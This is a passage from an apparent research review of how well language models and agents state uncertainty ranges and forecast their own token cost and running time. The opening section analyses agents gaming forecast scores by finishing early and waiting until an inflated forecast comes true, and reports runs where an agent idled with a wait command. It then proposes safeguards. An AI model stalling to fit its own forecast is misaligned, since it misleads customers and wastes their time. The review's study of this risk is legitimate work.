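This is the ordinary log score for everything the evaluator sees, so it is proper and doesn't require dropping any runs.

### Forecasts that the agent can make come true

An agent that forecasts its own running time can finish early and wait until the forecast comes true. Suppose it believes a job needs 15 hours, with a standard deviation of 3. An honest forecast has an expected log score of 2.52 and an expected CRPS of 1.69 hours. If the agent instead forecasts 30 hours with a standard deviation of 0.1, and delays stopping to match that forecast, the scores improve to −0.88 and 0.06 hours, but the customer waits an extra 15 hours on average.

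Agents can already time their stopping well enough to do this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on each task for a full period, such as 20 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. The researchers could classify 158 of its transcripts. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful.

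The users had told the agent to fill the time, and nobody was scoring it on a forecast of its own. So the runs in which it slept show that an agent can wait until its time runs out, but not that it would do so to improve a forecasting score.

Proper scoring rules were designed for forecasters who cannot influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper made this assumption explicitly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop it in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), where they let the true probabilities depend on the forecast. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct once the agent has made it. A forecast that isn't a fixed point misstates what the agent believes will happen.

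When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the true chance it produces. Suppose an agent forecasts the chance that a team will finish by Friday, and an optimistic forecast encourages the team. Each 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 3 points, and the only fixed point is 70%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this honest forecast has an expected score of 0.210. A forecast of 85% raises the true chance to only 74.5%, so it is 10.5 points too high, but its expected score is 0.201. The agent gains because exaggerating makes the outcome more certain, which makes it easier to score well.

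Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this. With two possible outcomes, an evaluator who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a score that keeps the error as small as desired, but accuracy then affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible influence of a given strength. Running times have many possible values, so the two-outcome solution is little help for predicting them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds rules that discourage manipulation, but in a model with yes-or-no outcomes and audits.

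Even a score that guaranteed fixed points would not stop an agent from waiting. The forecast of 30 hours is accurate, since the agent does take 30 hours, so the fault is in the agent's behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% have the same expected score, which is better than that of 60%. The AI therefore has no reason to choose 10%, which would probably leave the bank safe, over 90%, which would probably ruin it.

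The practical remedy is to take the forecast in one session and measure the running time in another, where the agent doesn't know what it forecast. The forecast then can't change the outcome, and ordinary proper scoring applies again. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this in their main forecasting test, after noting that a forecast made in the same turn as the work could change how long the agent works. Their earlier experiments don't show whether it does, because the two designs used different model versions. BAGEN finishes the run first, then replays the beginning to the agent and asks how much more the run will need, so the answer can't affect the result.

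Separate sessions have limits, though:

- Notes or files that carry over between sessions could reveal the forecast, so both sessions need a clean workspace.
- If developers train one model on the combined result, it could learn to take a standard time for every job and always forecast that time, without passing any message between sessions. Training only the forecasts, on runs already recorded, avoids this.
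- A manager who sees the forecast may set a deadline to match, and the work may expand to fill it. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the forecast sealed until the job ends.

In normal use, an agent usually gives the customer its forecast and then does the job itself, so a good result from separate sessions may not apply. An evaluator could test this by showing the working agent its earlier forecast on a random half of the jobs. If those jobs end closer to the forecast than the others, the agent is probably adjusting its work to match the forecast. Recording when the useful work ended, as well as when the session ended, would show how much of the difference came from waiting.

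## How accurate are language models' ranges for unknown quantities?

Language models usually state ranges that are too narrow. In three studies where models gave ranges at a fixed confidence level, every model's ranges contained the true value less often than that level implied, though some models came much closer than others.

| Study | Questions | Models include | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
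| Hobor and colleagues | 400 population statistics | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 order-of-magnitude puzzles | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99% | about 65% |
| *QuantSightBench* | 1,000 future events | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data on personality, health and jobs, so that models could not recall a published figure. Epstein and colleagues took puzzles from a school science contest, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The questions in *QuantSightBench* come from news articles and concern events between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' documented training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. With 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated model would almost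 never score below 87%, so chance doesn't explain even the best result, Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Readers can't use these figures to rank models across studies. Two of the studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% ranges contained 43% of the population statistics in one, and its 90% ranges contained 65% to 73% of the future outcomes in the other, depending on how much reasoning it did. The questions and their wording must explain much of the difference.

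### What a "95% confidence interval" may mean

In their example prompt, Hobor and colleagues ask for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey figure, that phrase normally refers to sampling error, which is how much the result would vary if the survey had reached different people. A model may therefore have given the margin of error of an imagined survey rather than its own uncertainty about the figure. But Hobor and colleagues scored the answers as credible intervals, meaning ranges to which the model assigns a 95% probability of containing the true value.

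This misreading could account for much of the shortfall. Suppose the true share is 30% and the model gives the margin of error for a survey of 1,000 people, which is 2.8 percentage points either way. Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, or 7 points here. If its errors follow a normal curve with that median error, margins of 2.8 points would contain the truth only about 22% of the time, which is in the middle of the reported results.

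Models are still overconfident when the wording is clearer, however. Renda and colleagues explicitly asked for uncertainty about the population figure, and models were overconfident on two of their three kinds of data. A model asked about pennies in Pennsylvania has no survey to imagine, and *QuantSightBench* asks for a "prediction interval" for an event that hasn't happened. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the finding that models are overconfident, but the range of 9% to 44% may overstate how overconfident they are. An evaluator could check by asking for "a range you are 95% sure contains the true figure" in half the questions.

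Bias also causes some of the misses. On questions from a large US health survey, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median prediction was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. On the survey's percentage questions, the models beat a constant guess of 50% only 61% of the time, compared with 89% on the personality questions.

### Full distributions and the five-record baseline

Renda and colleagues asked models for whole distributions instead of ranges, for 178 statistics. Each statistic is an average for a narrow group, such as the funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. They divided each model's CRPS by that of a baseline, which drew five records at random from the group and estimated the average from those. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

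| Model | Jobs | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |

Renda and colleagues present these ratios as a measure of calibration, but the CRPS also depends on accuracy, and here better ratios did not mean better calibration. The ratios are worst for jobs, where the models' stated uncertainty was, if anything, too large, and best for company finance, where it was clearly too small. On a calibrated normal curve, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, but for company finance, even the best models' ranges had to extend about three standard deviations to cover 80%. The ratios probably look good there because company funding varies so widely that five companies give a poor estimate of the average.

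The ratios are more useful for measuring how much information a model's forecasts contain. If both forecasts are normal and calibrated, the CRPS is proportional to the standard deviation, and the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A ratio of 2.42 then corresponds to 5/2.42², or about 0.85 records. Renda and colleagues describe the models' distributions as about as informative as five records. That estimate fits company finance but is far too high for jobs.

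The distributions are still useful as a starting point. Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with five real records. In each domain, the result was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone in about 70% of cases.

All the models tended to overestimate: more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' stated distributions. Hobor and colleagues found the opposite bias on health percentages, so shifting all estimates in the same direction would not correct both biases.

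### Does the requested percentage change the range?

A model's ranges should get wider as the requested confidence rises, so that they contain the true answer more often. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it about as often at every level they tested, with rates of 63%, 59% and 64% for requested confidence of 90%, 95% and 99%. They propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this. In their theory, the model has a reasonable distribution for the answer, but each response is based on a randomly placed slice of that distribution, as if the slice were the whole.

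If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range at level 1 − α covers 1 − α of the slice and therefore β(1 − α) of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. With 500 questions, the observed figures are within about two standard errors of these predictions.

A simpler explanation that also fits is that the model ignores the percentage, as Jørgensen's software developers seemed to when asked for 80% or 98% ranges. Asking for 50% ranges would help distinguish the two explanations, because coverage should be about 33% under the tunnel theory but stay near 60% if the model ignores the percentage.

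The theory also suggests that an evaluator could correct the ranges by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the honest range for any β, but report no experiment testing it. The proof also assumes that the model's full distribution is right. If that distribution were wrong, every answer would carry the same error.

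The prompt required whole powers of ten, but rounding can't explain why coverage was too low, because a well-calibrated range for a whole-number outcome contains at least the stated probability. Rounding can make coverage look flat across confidence levels. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 6%, 88% and 6% to three neighbouring powers, its central 90%, 95% and 99% ranges are all the same.

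The official answers are also approximate, and some may be wrong by a power of ten, but the typical miss seems to have been larger than that. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same ranges at the 90% and 99% levels, its interval scores of 27.9 and 237.6 imply that the ranges were 4.6 powers of ten wide on average and that the misses averaged about three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. A few enormous misses could dominate that average, though.

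GPT-4o-mini's written ranges also showed less uncertainty than its internal probabilities. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities the model gave to each possible whole-number answer, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. At the 90% level, the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 despite the higher coverage, but at the 99% level it improved from 237.6 to 191.0.

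GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones widen their ranges more when asked for a higher percentage. *QuantSightBench* asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels, but not wide enough, and the gap between stated and actual coverage grew with the level. If errors were normal and every range were too narrow by the same factor, the gap would not grow this way. With every stated standard deviation half what it should be, for example, it would shrink from 32 points at the 80% level to 28 points at the 95% level. The models must either widen their ranges too little as the percentage rises or underestimate how often very large errors occur.

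Leaving the percentage out of the question lowered coverage from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. This counts as worse calibration on the benchmark, but the coverage would be nearly right if the question were read as asking for a 70% range.

### When the evaluator chooses the width

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the question with a test called LifeEval, which sets the ranges and asks for the probabilities. The researchers gave eleven models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. They calculated the correct probability for each guess from US government life tables, so the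 results don't depend on when particular people died.

The table shows the averages for the narrowest and widest windows. The last two columns convert them into standard deviations, assuming lifespans are roughly normally distributed and ignoring differences between ages.

| Window | Stated probability | True probability | Standard deviation implied by stated | Implied by true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
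| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 3.4 years | 12.4 years |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 15.8 years | 11.7 years |

The true probabilities are consistent with a single spread of about 12 years. The models' stated probabilities implied that lifespans were highly predictable when the window was narrow and less predictable than they really are when it was wide, so no single spread fits them. An evaluator who tested only one window could find the same models badly overconfident or somewhat too cautious, depending on its width.

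Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better. The five in the study, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average probability of 53.5% when the true average was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models gave an average of 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Some of the chat models were small and older, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

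Memorised figures may also have helped, because the life tables are public. An AI judge found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751. On the 692 answers where the judge found no evidence at all, the percentages Sonnet 3.7 stated averaged 52.7%, against a true figure of 54.3%. The judge saw only the written reasoning and could have missed memorised figures that the model didn't mention. Still, Sonnet 3.7's result suggests that a model can judge its uncertainty well on average for a familiar quantity without quoting the answer from a table.

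### Reasoning effort, search and model size

Larger models generally gave better ranges. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time (its coverage), compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall, more reasoning effort made ranges wider but had no significant effect on coverage. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Renda and colleagues also found little benefit from more effort with o4-mini, and little difference between asking for a distribution's parameters, its quantiles, or its mean and standard deviation.

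*QuantSightBench* found a modest benefit for some models when it supplied background information with each question.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | not available | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 78% | 76% |

Effort may help more when a question comes with facts to reason from than when the model has to recall an obscure statistic. Even so, none of these models came close to 90%.

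Search had mixed effects too. Hobor and colleagues gave some models web search on 25 questions per dataset, and the models became less accurate overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median absolute error more than doubled. In *QuantSightBench*, searching the news archive generally improved the ranges, and weaker models gained most. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where models searched once to 65% where they searched five times, probably because they searched more on harder questions. Coverage was also lower for large numbers: for most models, it exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% when the answer was over 100,000.

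The evidence is less clear on whether models give wider ranges when they are more likely to be wrong. *QuantSightBench* reports that wider ranges went with larger errors for every model, after both were divided by the true value. That division can create the pattern by itself. Suppose a model always answers "50 to 150". If the true value is 100, the range's relative width is 1 and its midpoint has no error. If the true value is 10, the relative width rises to 10 and the relative error to 9, although the range is the same. Renda and colleagues avoided this problem by correlating stated uncertainty with accuracy directly. They found that stated uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy on health data, but not reliably on jobs or company finance.

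### The newest models

More recent models still give ranges that are too narrow, even when they calculate the ranges from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented scenarios with computer-generated data. Each model had to estimate the effect of one variable on another and give a 95% range. The researchers had built the scenarios, so they knew the true effects, and no model could have memorised them.

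The ranges contained the truth less than 95% of the time on both of the study's exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow to include it. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra did best on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the data could answer the question, but came fourth overall because of its weak ranges. When Leban and colleagues ran it ten times on a smaller set of tasks, ranges were its least reliable kind of answer.

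In the hardest tasks, the agents had only noisy measurements of some important variables. A textbook margin of error that treats those measurements as exact would be too narrow, which may explain some of the misses. If so, the mistake is similar to the survey misreading, because in both cases the range covers sampling error but not the other reasons the estimate could be wrong.

### Are people any better?

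People are also too certain that they know the truth, which psychologists call overprecision. Michael and colleagues note that the pattern in LifeEval matches the "hard-easy" effect in human judgement, where people are most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. This leaves confidence too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

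None of these studies gave people and models the same range questions, so they don't show whether people or models are more overprecise. People may also be poor at correcting for a model's overconfidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that input from a language model made people's answers to reasoning problems more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. The study looked at confidence in answers, not ranges.

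## How well do agents forecast their own cost and running time?

Agents forecast their own token use and running time poorly, but part of the error is unavoidable because two runs of the same task can use very different numbers of tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models each attempted 500 real software repairs four times. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another by the same model on the same task.

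Thirtyfold gaps are rare. On average, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the logarithm of cost follows a normal curve, four runs span 2.06 standard deviations on average, so a twofold gap implies a standard deviation of ln 2/2.06, or 0.34, which is a factor of 1.4 in either direction. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the spread directly by running each prompt 15 times on the model Kimi K3, and found a similar factor of 1.34. With that spread, even an agent that knew the exact distribution of a job's cost would need a 90% range from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the median, and its best single guess would typically be off by a factor of 1.26. A thirtyfold gap would practically never occur on such a curve, so some tasks must vary far more than others, or the real distribution must have a much longer tail.

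Other differences in cost depend on things that an agent could know in advance. Smékal made 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software repairs, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. The average cost per run rose from 12 cents at the lowest reasoning effort to 56 cents at the highest. Shortening a detailed description to a brief account of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30% overall, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. The dollar spread between repeated runs grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so a range stated as a ratio suits both cheap and expensive jobs.

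### Token estimates before the work starts

Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code with its usual tools, then asked it to estimate how many tokens each stage of the repair would use. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens (the text the model writes). Input tokens (the text the model reads) were harder to predict for every model except Kimi K2.

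Run-to-run variation can't explain correlations this low. The median costs of Smékal's five tasks ranged from 11 cents to $1.16. With a spread that wide, forecasts based only on each task's typical cost would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the logarithm of a single run's cost. Bai and colleagues used raw token counts, which give a few huge runs more influence, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

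All eight models also underestimated their token use. The bias was worst for input tokens, where the estimates stayed low even when actual use reached millions. The models still underestimated without the prompt's worked example, which might have biased their estimates downward.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the forecast as on the repair, and had moderate correlations.

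Human judgments of difficulty are poor predictors of how many tokens agents will use. Professional developers rated how long each repair would take a person, and these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the agents' token use. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.

### Ranges for token use

Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of their token use, and compared the resulting 90% ranges with those of TokenCast, a statistical model they had trained on earlier runs. Both made forecasts before the task, at two points around each call (one request to the language model), and after each call for the rest of the task. Lower interval scores are better, and "k" means thousands of tokens.

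| Forecast | Coverage, agent | Coverage, TokenCast | Width, agent | Width, TokenCast | Interval score, agent | Interval score, TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, before it starts | 52.7% | 82.0% | 354k | 753k | 3,335k | 1,548k |
| One call, before it starts | 73.0% | 89.8% | 223 | 315 | 638 | 549 |
| One call, while the model is writing | 75.2% | 92.8% | 237 | 319 | 732 | 576 |
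| Rest of the task, after a call | 77.0% | 91.2% | 232k | 379k | 942k | 574k |

At the start of a task, 47.3% of runs fell outside the agents' predicted range, and those runs missed it by about 315,000 tokens on average, almost the full width of the range. This distance is calculated from the agents' interval score. Subtracting the width and dividing by 20, the penalty factor at the 90% level, gives an average distance outside the range of 149,000 tokens over all runs, which is then divided by the share of runs that missed.

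These figures come from repeated runs of 48 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to hit or miss together. If each task counts as one outcome, a calibrated forecaster's coverage would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The agents' 52.7% is more than eight standard errors below 90%. TokenCast's 82.0% is less than two standard errors below, so its shortfall could be due to chance.

TokenCast's advantage in forecasts made before a task seems to come mainly from its wider ranges, because its median estimates were often no better than the agents' own. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two sets of medians for six models on software repairs and search questions, and the agent's estimate had the smaller average error in 7 of the 12 pairings of model and task type. The comparison of ranges was also uneven, because Ouyang and colleagues had adjusted TokenCast's ranges using errors on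 separate tasks, while the agents got no such feedback.

Once a run was under way, TokenCast's estimates became much better than the agents'. When estimating the tokens left in a software repair, GPT-5.4 was off by 126,000 on average and TokenCast by 80,000. Always guessing the median from past repairs, regardless of progress, would have been off by 130,000. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than that, though it had seen its own progress but no records of past runs.

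### Forecasting what is left to spend

In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the run up to that turn, with a summary of the resources it had used so far. The model had to give a range for what it would still need or declare the task impossible. Because the forecasts were made after the run, the resources used to make them didn't count towards the totals being forecast.

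The study tested five models on software repairs, search questions, Sokoban puzzles and a simulated warehouse. The warehouse agent makes purchasing decisions over 24 weeks, with limits on money, time and storage space. The table shows how often the ranges contained the actual amount.

| Model | Software repairs | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
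| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The prompts did not specify a confidence level, so these rates cannot be compared with a target. Still, in 19 of the 20 pairings, the actual amount was outside the range more than half the time.

Being good at a task didn't make a model good at forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecast quality. For hit rates alone, the correlation calculated from their published figures is 0.44 across the 15 pairings that have a success rate. That correlation is due entirely to Qwen3-235B, which did badly on both measures, and among the other four models it is −0.06.

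Forecasts didn't reliably improve as a run went on. On Sokoban, Gemini's judgments of whether it would succeed were better over the whole run than on the first turn, while Qwen's judgments on software repairs got worse. In the warehouse, the agents usually forecast storage use better than a simple rule that assumes use will continue at its average rate so far, but they often failed to beat the same rule when forecasting spending.

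Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because an agent that correctly estimates a 70% chance of success should answer "possible", and 30% of those runs will still fail. But Qwen3-235B was clearly overconfident on Sokoban, where it solved 7% of the puzzles and its score for first-turn judgments was almost exactly what it would have got by calling every puzzle possible.

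Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the agent called the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also stop some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished job. Suppose half of all runs fail, each failed run costs $2, and early stopping saves half of that cost but lowers the success rate by 3 points. The saving averages 50 cents per run, so early stopping is worthwhile only if a finished job is worth less than about $17.

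### One trial run

Smékal found that running a task once made its cost much easier to predict. Smékal's method learns from four tasks how cost varies with the description and reasoning effort. It then forecasts the average cost of a fifth task under 32 combinations of the two. Without a trial run of the fifth task, the median error was 161%. One trial, costing about 11 cents, cut the error to 36%. Three trials cut it to 29%, and ten cut it to 25%.

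The 161% error without a trial is a weak baseline. The method learns only relative costs from the other four tasks, so without a trial it assumes a fixed overall cost level for the new one, even though typical costs differed tenfold among the five tasks. Judging by the tasks' median costs, a forecast based on the average of the other four would have missed by roughly 70%, so one trial still cuts the error by about half. For individual runs at the same reasoning effort, one trial raised the correlation between forecast and actual cost from 0.08 to 0.72, well above the 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found for agents' own estimates, although five tasks are too few for a close comparison.

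Further trials help less because they only average out run-to-run variation. With a spread of 1.34, that variation alone would cause a median error of about 20% after one trial and 6% after ten. Most of the 25% error that remains after ten trials must come from differences in how the description and reasoning effort affect each task.

A budget for one run also has to be larger than the published margins, which are for the average cost over 15 runs. After one trial, 1.9 times the forecast was enough to cover that average for 90% of the combinations. If forecast error and the variation between runs are both normal on the log scale, the same coverage for a single run takes about 2.1 times the forecast.

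The trial run itself usually completes the job, since Kimi K3's success rate on each task was between 86% and almost 100%. The method is therefore useful for recurring jobs, or for deciding whether a more expensive setting is affordable, but it can't predict a job's cost before any work has begun.

### Running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from exam questions that take minutes to research projects that can take many hours. All three agents usually overestimated the time they would need, Fable 5.1 in 63% of its forecasts, GPT-6 Astra in 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%.

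The typical miss factor, which is the exponential of the average absolute log error, can be converted into the width of a calibrated 90% range. If log errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute log error is 0.798 times their standard deviation. Astra's typical miss factor of 2.9 therefore implies a standard deviation of ln 2.9/0.798, or 1.33. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is a factor of e^2.19, or about 9. For a forecast of 15 minutes, the range would run from under 2 minutes to 2¼ hours.

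Part of each agent's error was a steady overestimate. The last column of the table shows how far a 90% range would have to extend either way once each forecast is divided by the agent's average overestimate.

| Agent | Typical miss factor | Average overestimate | Factor for a 90% range, if errors are centred | Factor after removing the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 times | 7.2 | 6.8 |
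| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.4 times | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 3 times | 15.7 | 7.2 |

Sol's forecasts look by far the worst before the correction, but after it they are about as informative as the other two agents'. The normal curve fits Sol's errors reasonably well, since it implies that 82% of the forecasts should be too high, and 83% were.

These factors show how wide the agents' ranges would need to be. The agents gave only single numbers, so the ranges they would have chosen are unknown.

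Each agent ran each task only once without a time limit, so some of the error is run-to-run variation. If running times vary between repeated runs about as much as costs do, this variation accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Astra's log errors, and most of the error comes from misestimating how long the task usually takes. When users told Astra how long to work, its running time typically differed from the requested time by a factor of only 1.2, but it could check a clock during those runs.

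### Why are token estimates too low and time estimates too high?

The agents may be basing their estimates on human working times. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people, but have no direct information about how fast they themselves run. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, and it often gave minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open models instead underestimated their times, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual times.

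Two results from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko support this explanation. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The agents don't seem to know how their speed differs from other models'. In an earlier experiment, Fable 5 and Sol estimated that a skilled person would take three to four times as long as they would themselves. They evidently allow for being faster than people, but not enough. On short tasks they made no such allowance, and forecasts in that experiment were also furthest above the actual times on the shortest tasks. People don't measure their work in tokens, so agents have no similar human reference for forecasting them.

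The difference might also arise because one study asked about remaining cost and another about total time, since an agent partway through a job may overlook work still to come. But agents also guessed too low when asked for totals before starting, both in Bai and colleagues' study, which asked for total tokens, and in a pilot test by Lin and colleagues.

The way providers count tokens explains some of the underestimate. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with every call, so the provider counts the same text again and again. If the first call reads L tokens and each call adds g more to the conversation, the total input over n calls is

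nL + g·n(n − 1)/2.

With L = 5,000, g = 2,000 and 20 calls, the total is 480,000 tokens, although the final conversation is only about 45,000 tokens. With 40 calls, the total is 1.76 million, so an agent that expects 20 calls but makes 40 will estimate almost four times too few tokens. This fits the finding by Bai and colleagues that input tokens have the larger bias. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because their agents also underestimated output tokens, and agents in BAGEN guessed too low even though Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens.

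The studies also used different tasks, but that doesn't seem to explain why their results differ. Bai and colleagues tested only software repairs, while nearly a quarter of the tasks in AgentTime were exam questions, and agents may overestimate their time on these because they are short. However, Sol and Fable's overestimates shrink only slowly as tasks get longer, and Astra's grow. On the fitted line, Fable would start to underestimate only when tasks were about 11 times as long as its typical one. Agents also overestimated their time in earlier experiments that used only programming tasks. Different models don't explain the results either, since GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's tests and underestimated its tokens in those by Bai and colleagues.

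Agents could underestimate tokens and overestimate time if they underestimate how much work a job needs but overestimate how long each piece of work takes. An agent that expects half the necessary steps, and thinks each will take four times as long as it does, will give a token estimate that is too low and a time estimate that is twice the actual time. In BAGEN's warehouse, where agents forecast money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens, their ranges were also more often too low than too high, which suggests that they underestimate the work itself. A researcher could test this explanation by asking one agent, on the same tasks, to predict the number of calls, the tokens per call and the seconds per call, and comparing each prediction with the recorded run.

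## Can past errors be used to correct the ranges?

If an agent's ranges were too narrow on past jobs, its user can widen the next ones by an amount taken from those jobs. The usual method is conformal adjustment. It needs only the stated ranges and the outcomes, so it works on any system, even one whose inner workings nobody can see. The version that Epstein and colleagues applied to language models has four steps:

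1. Collect n earlier cases, each with a stated range from L to U and an outcome y.
2. For each case, take the larger of L − y and y − U. This is the distance by which the outcome missed the range, and it is negative if the outcome fell inside.
3. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the stated confidence level.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance, or inwards if it is negative.

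For the ten invented jobs and 90% ranges, the rank is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the adjustment is the largest of the ten distances. Job 4 ran 3.8 hours past the end of its range, further than any other job, so every new range gets an extra 3.8 hours at each end.

The method works because the new job's distance is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven. It has a 10 in 11 chance of not being the largest, in which case the widened range contains the outcome. The same argument for any n gives coverage of at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the errors and however bad the original ranges were. It requires the earlier and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails if, for example, ten small coding jobs are followed by a large design job.

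### Adding hours or multiplying the width

Adding a fixed amount widens the range for a two-hour job by as much as the range for a two-month job. Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to each range's stated width, because their questions mixed percentages with quantities in the thousands. They divided each past error by the width of its stated range, then used the ratio at the required rank to scale new ranges. On the ten jobs, job 9 has the largest error relative to stated width, at 3.1 standard deviations. The 90% ranges originally extended 1.645 standard deviations either way, so extending them to 3.1 makes them 1.9 times as wide.

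| New forecast | Original 90% range | With fixed addition | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, standard deviation 1 | 4.4 to 7.6 | 0.6 to 11.4 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| 50 hours, standard deviation 10 | 33.6 to 66.4 | 29.8 to 70.2 | 19.0 to 81.0 |

Both corrections have the same guarantee, but the fixed addition makes the short job's range almost useless and barely changes the long one's. Scaling is better if errors tend to grow with the stated width. If the widths are unrelated to the errors, scaling just magnifies their randomness, and it can't widen a range that an agent gives as a single number.

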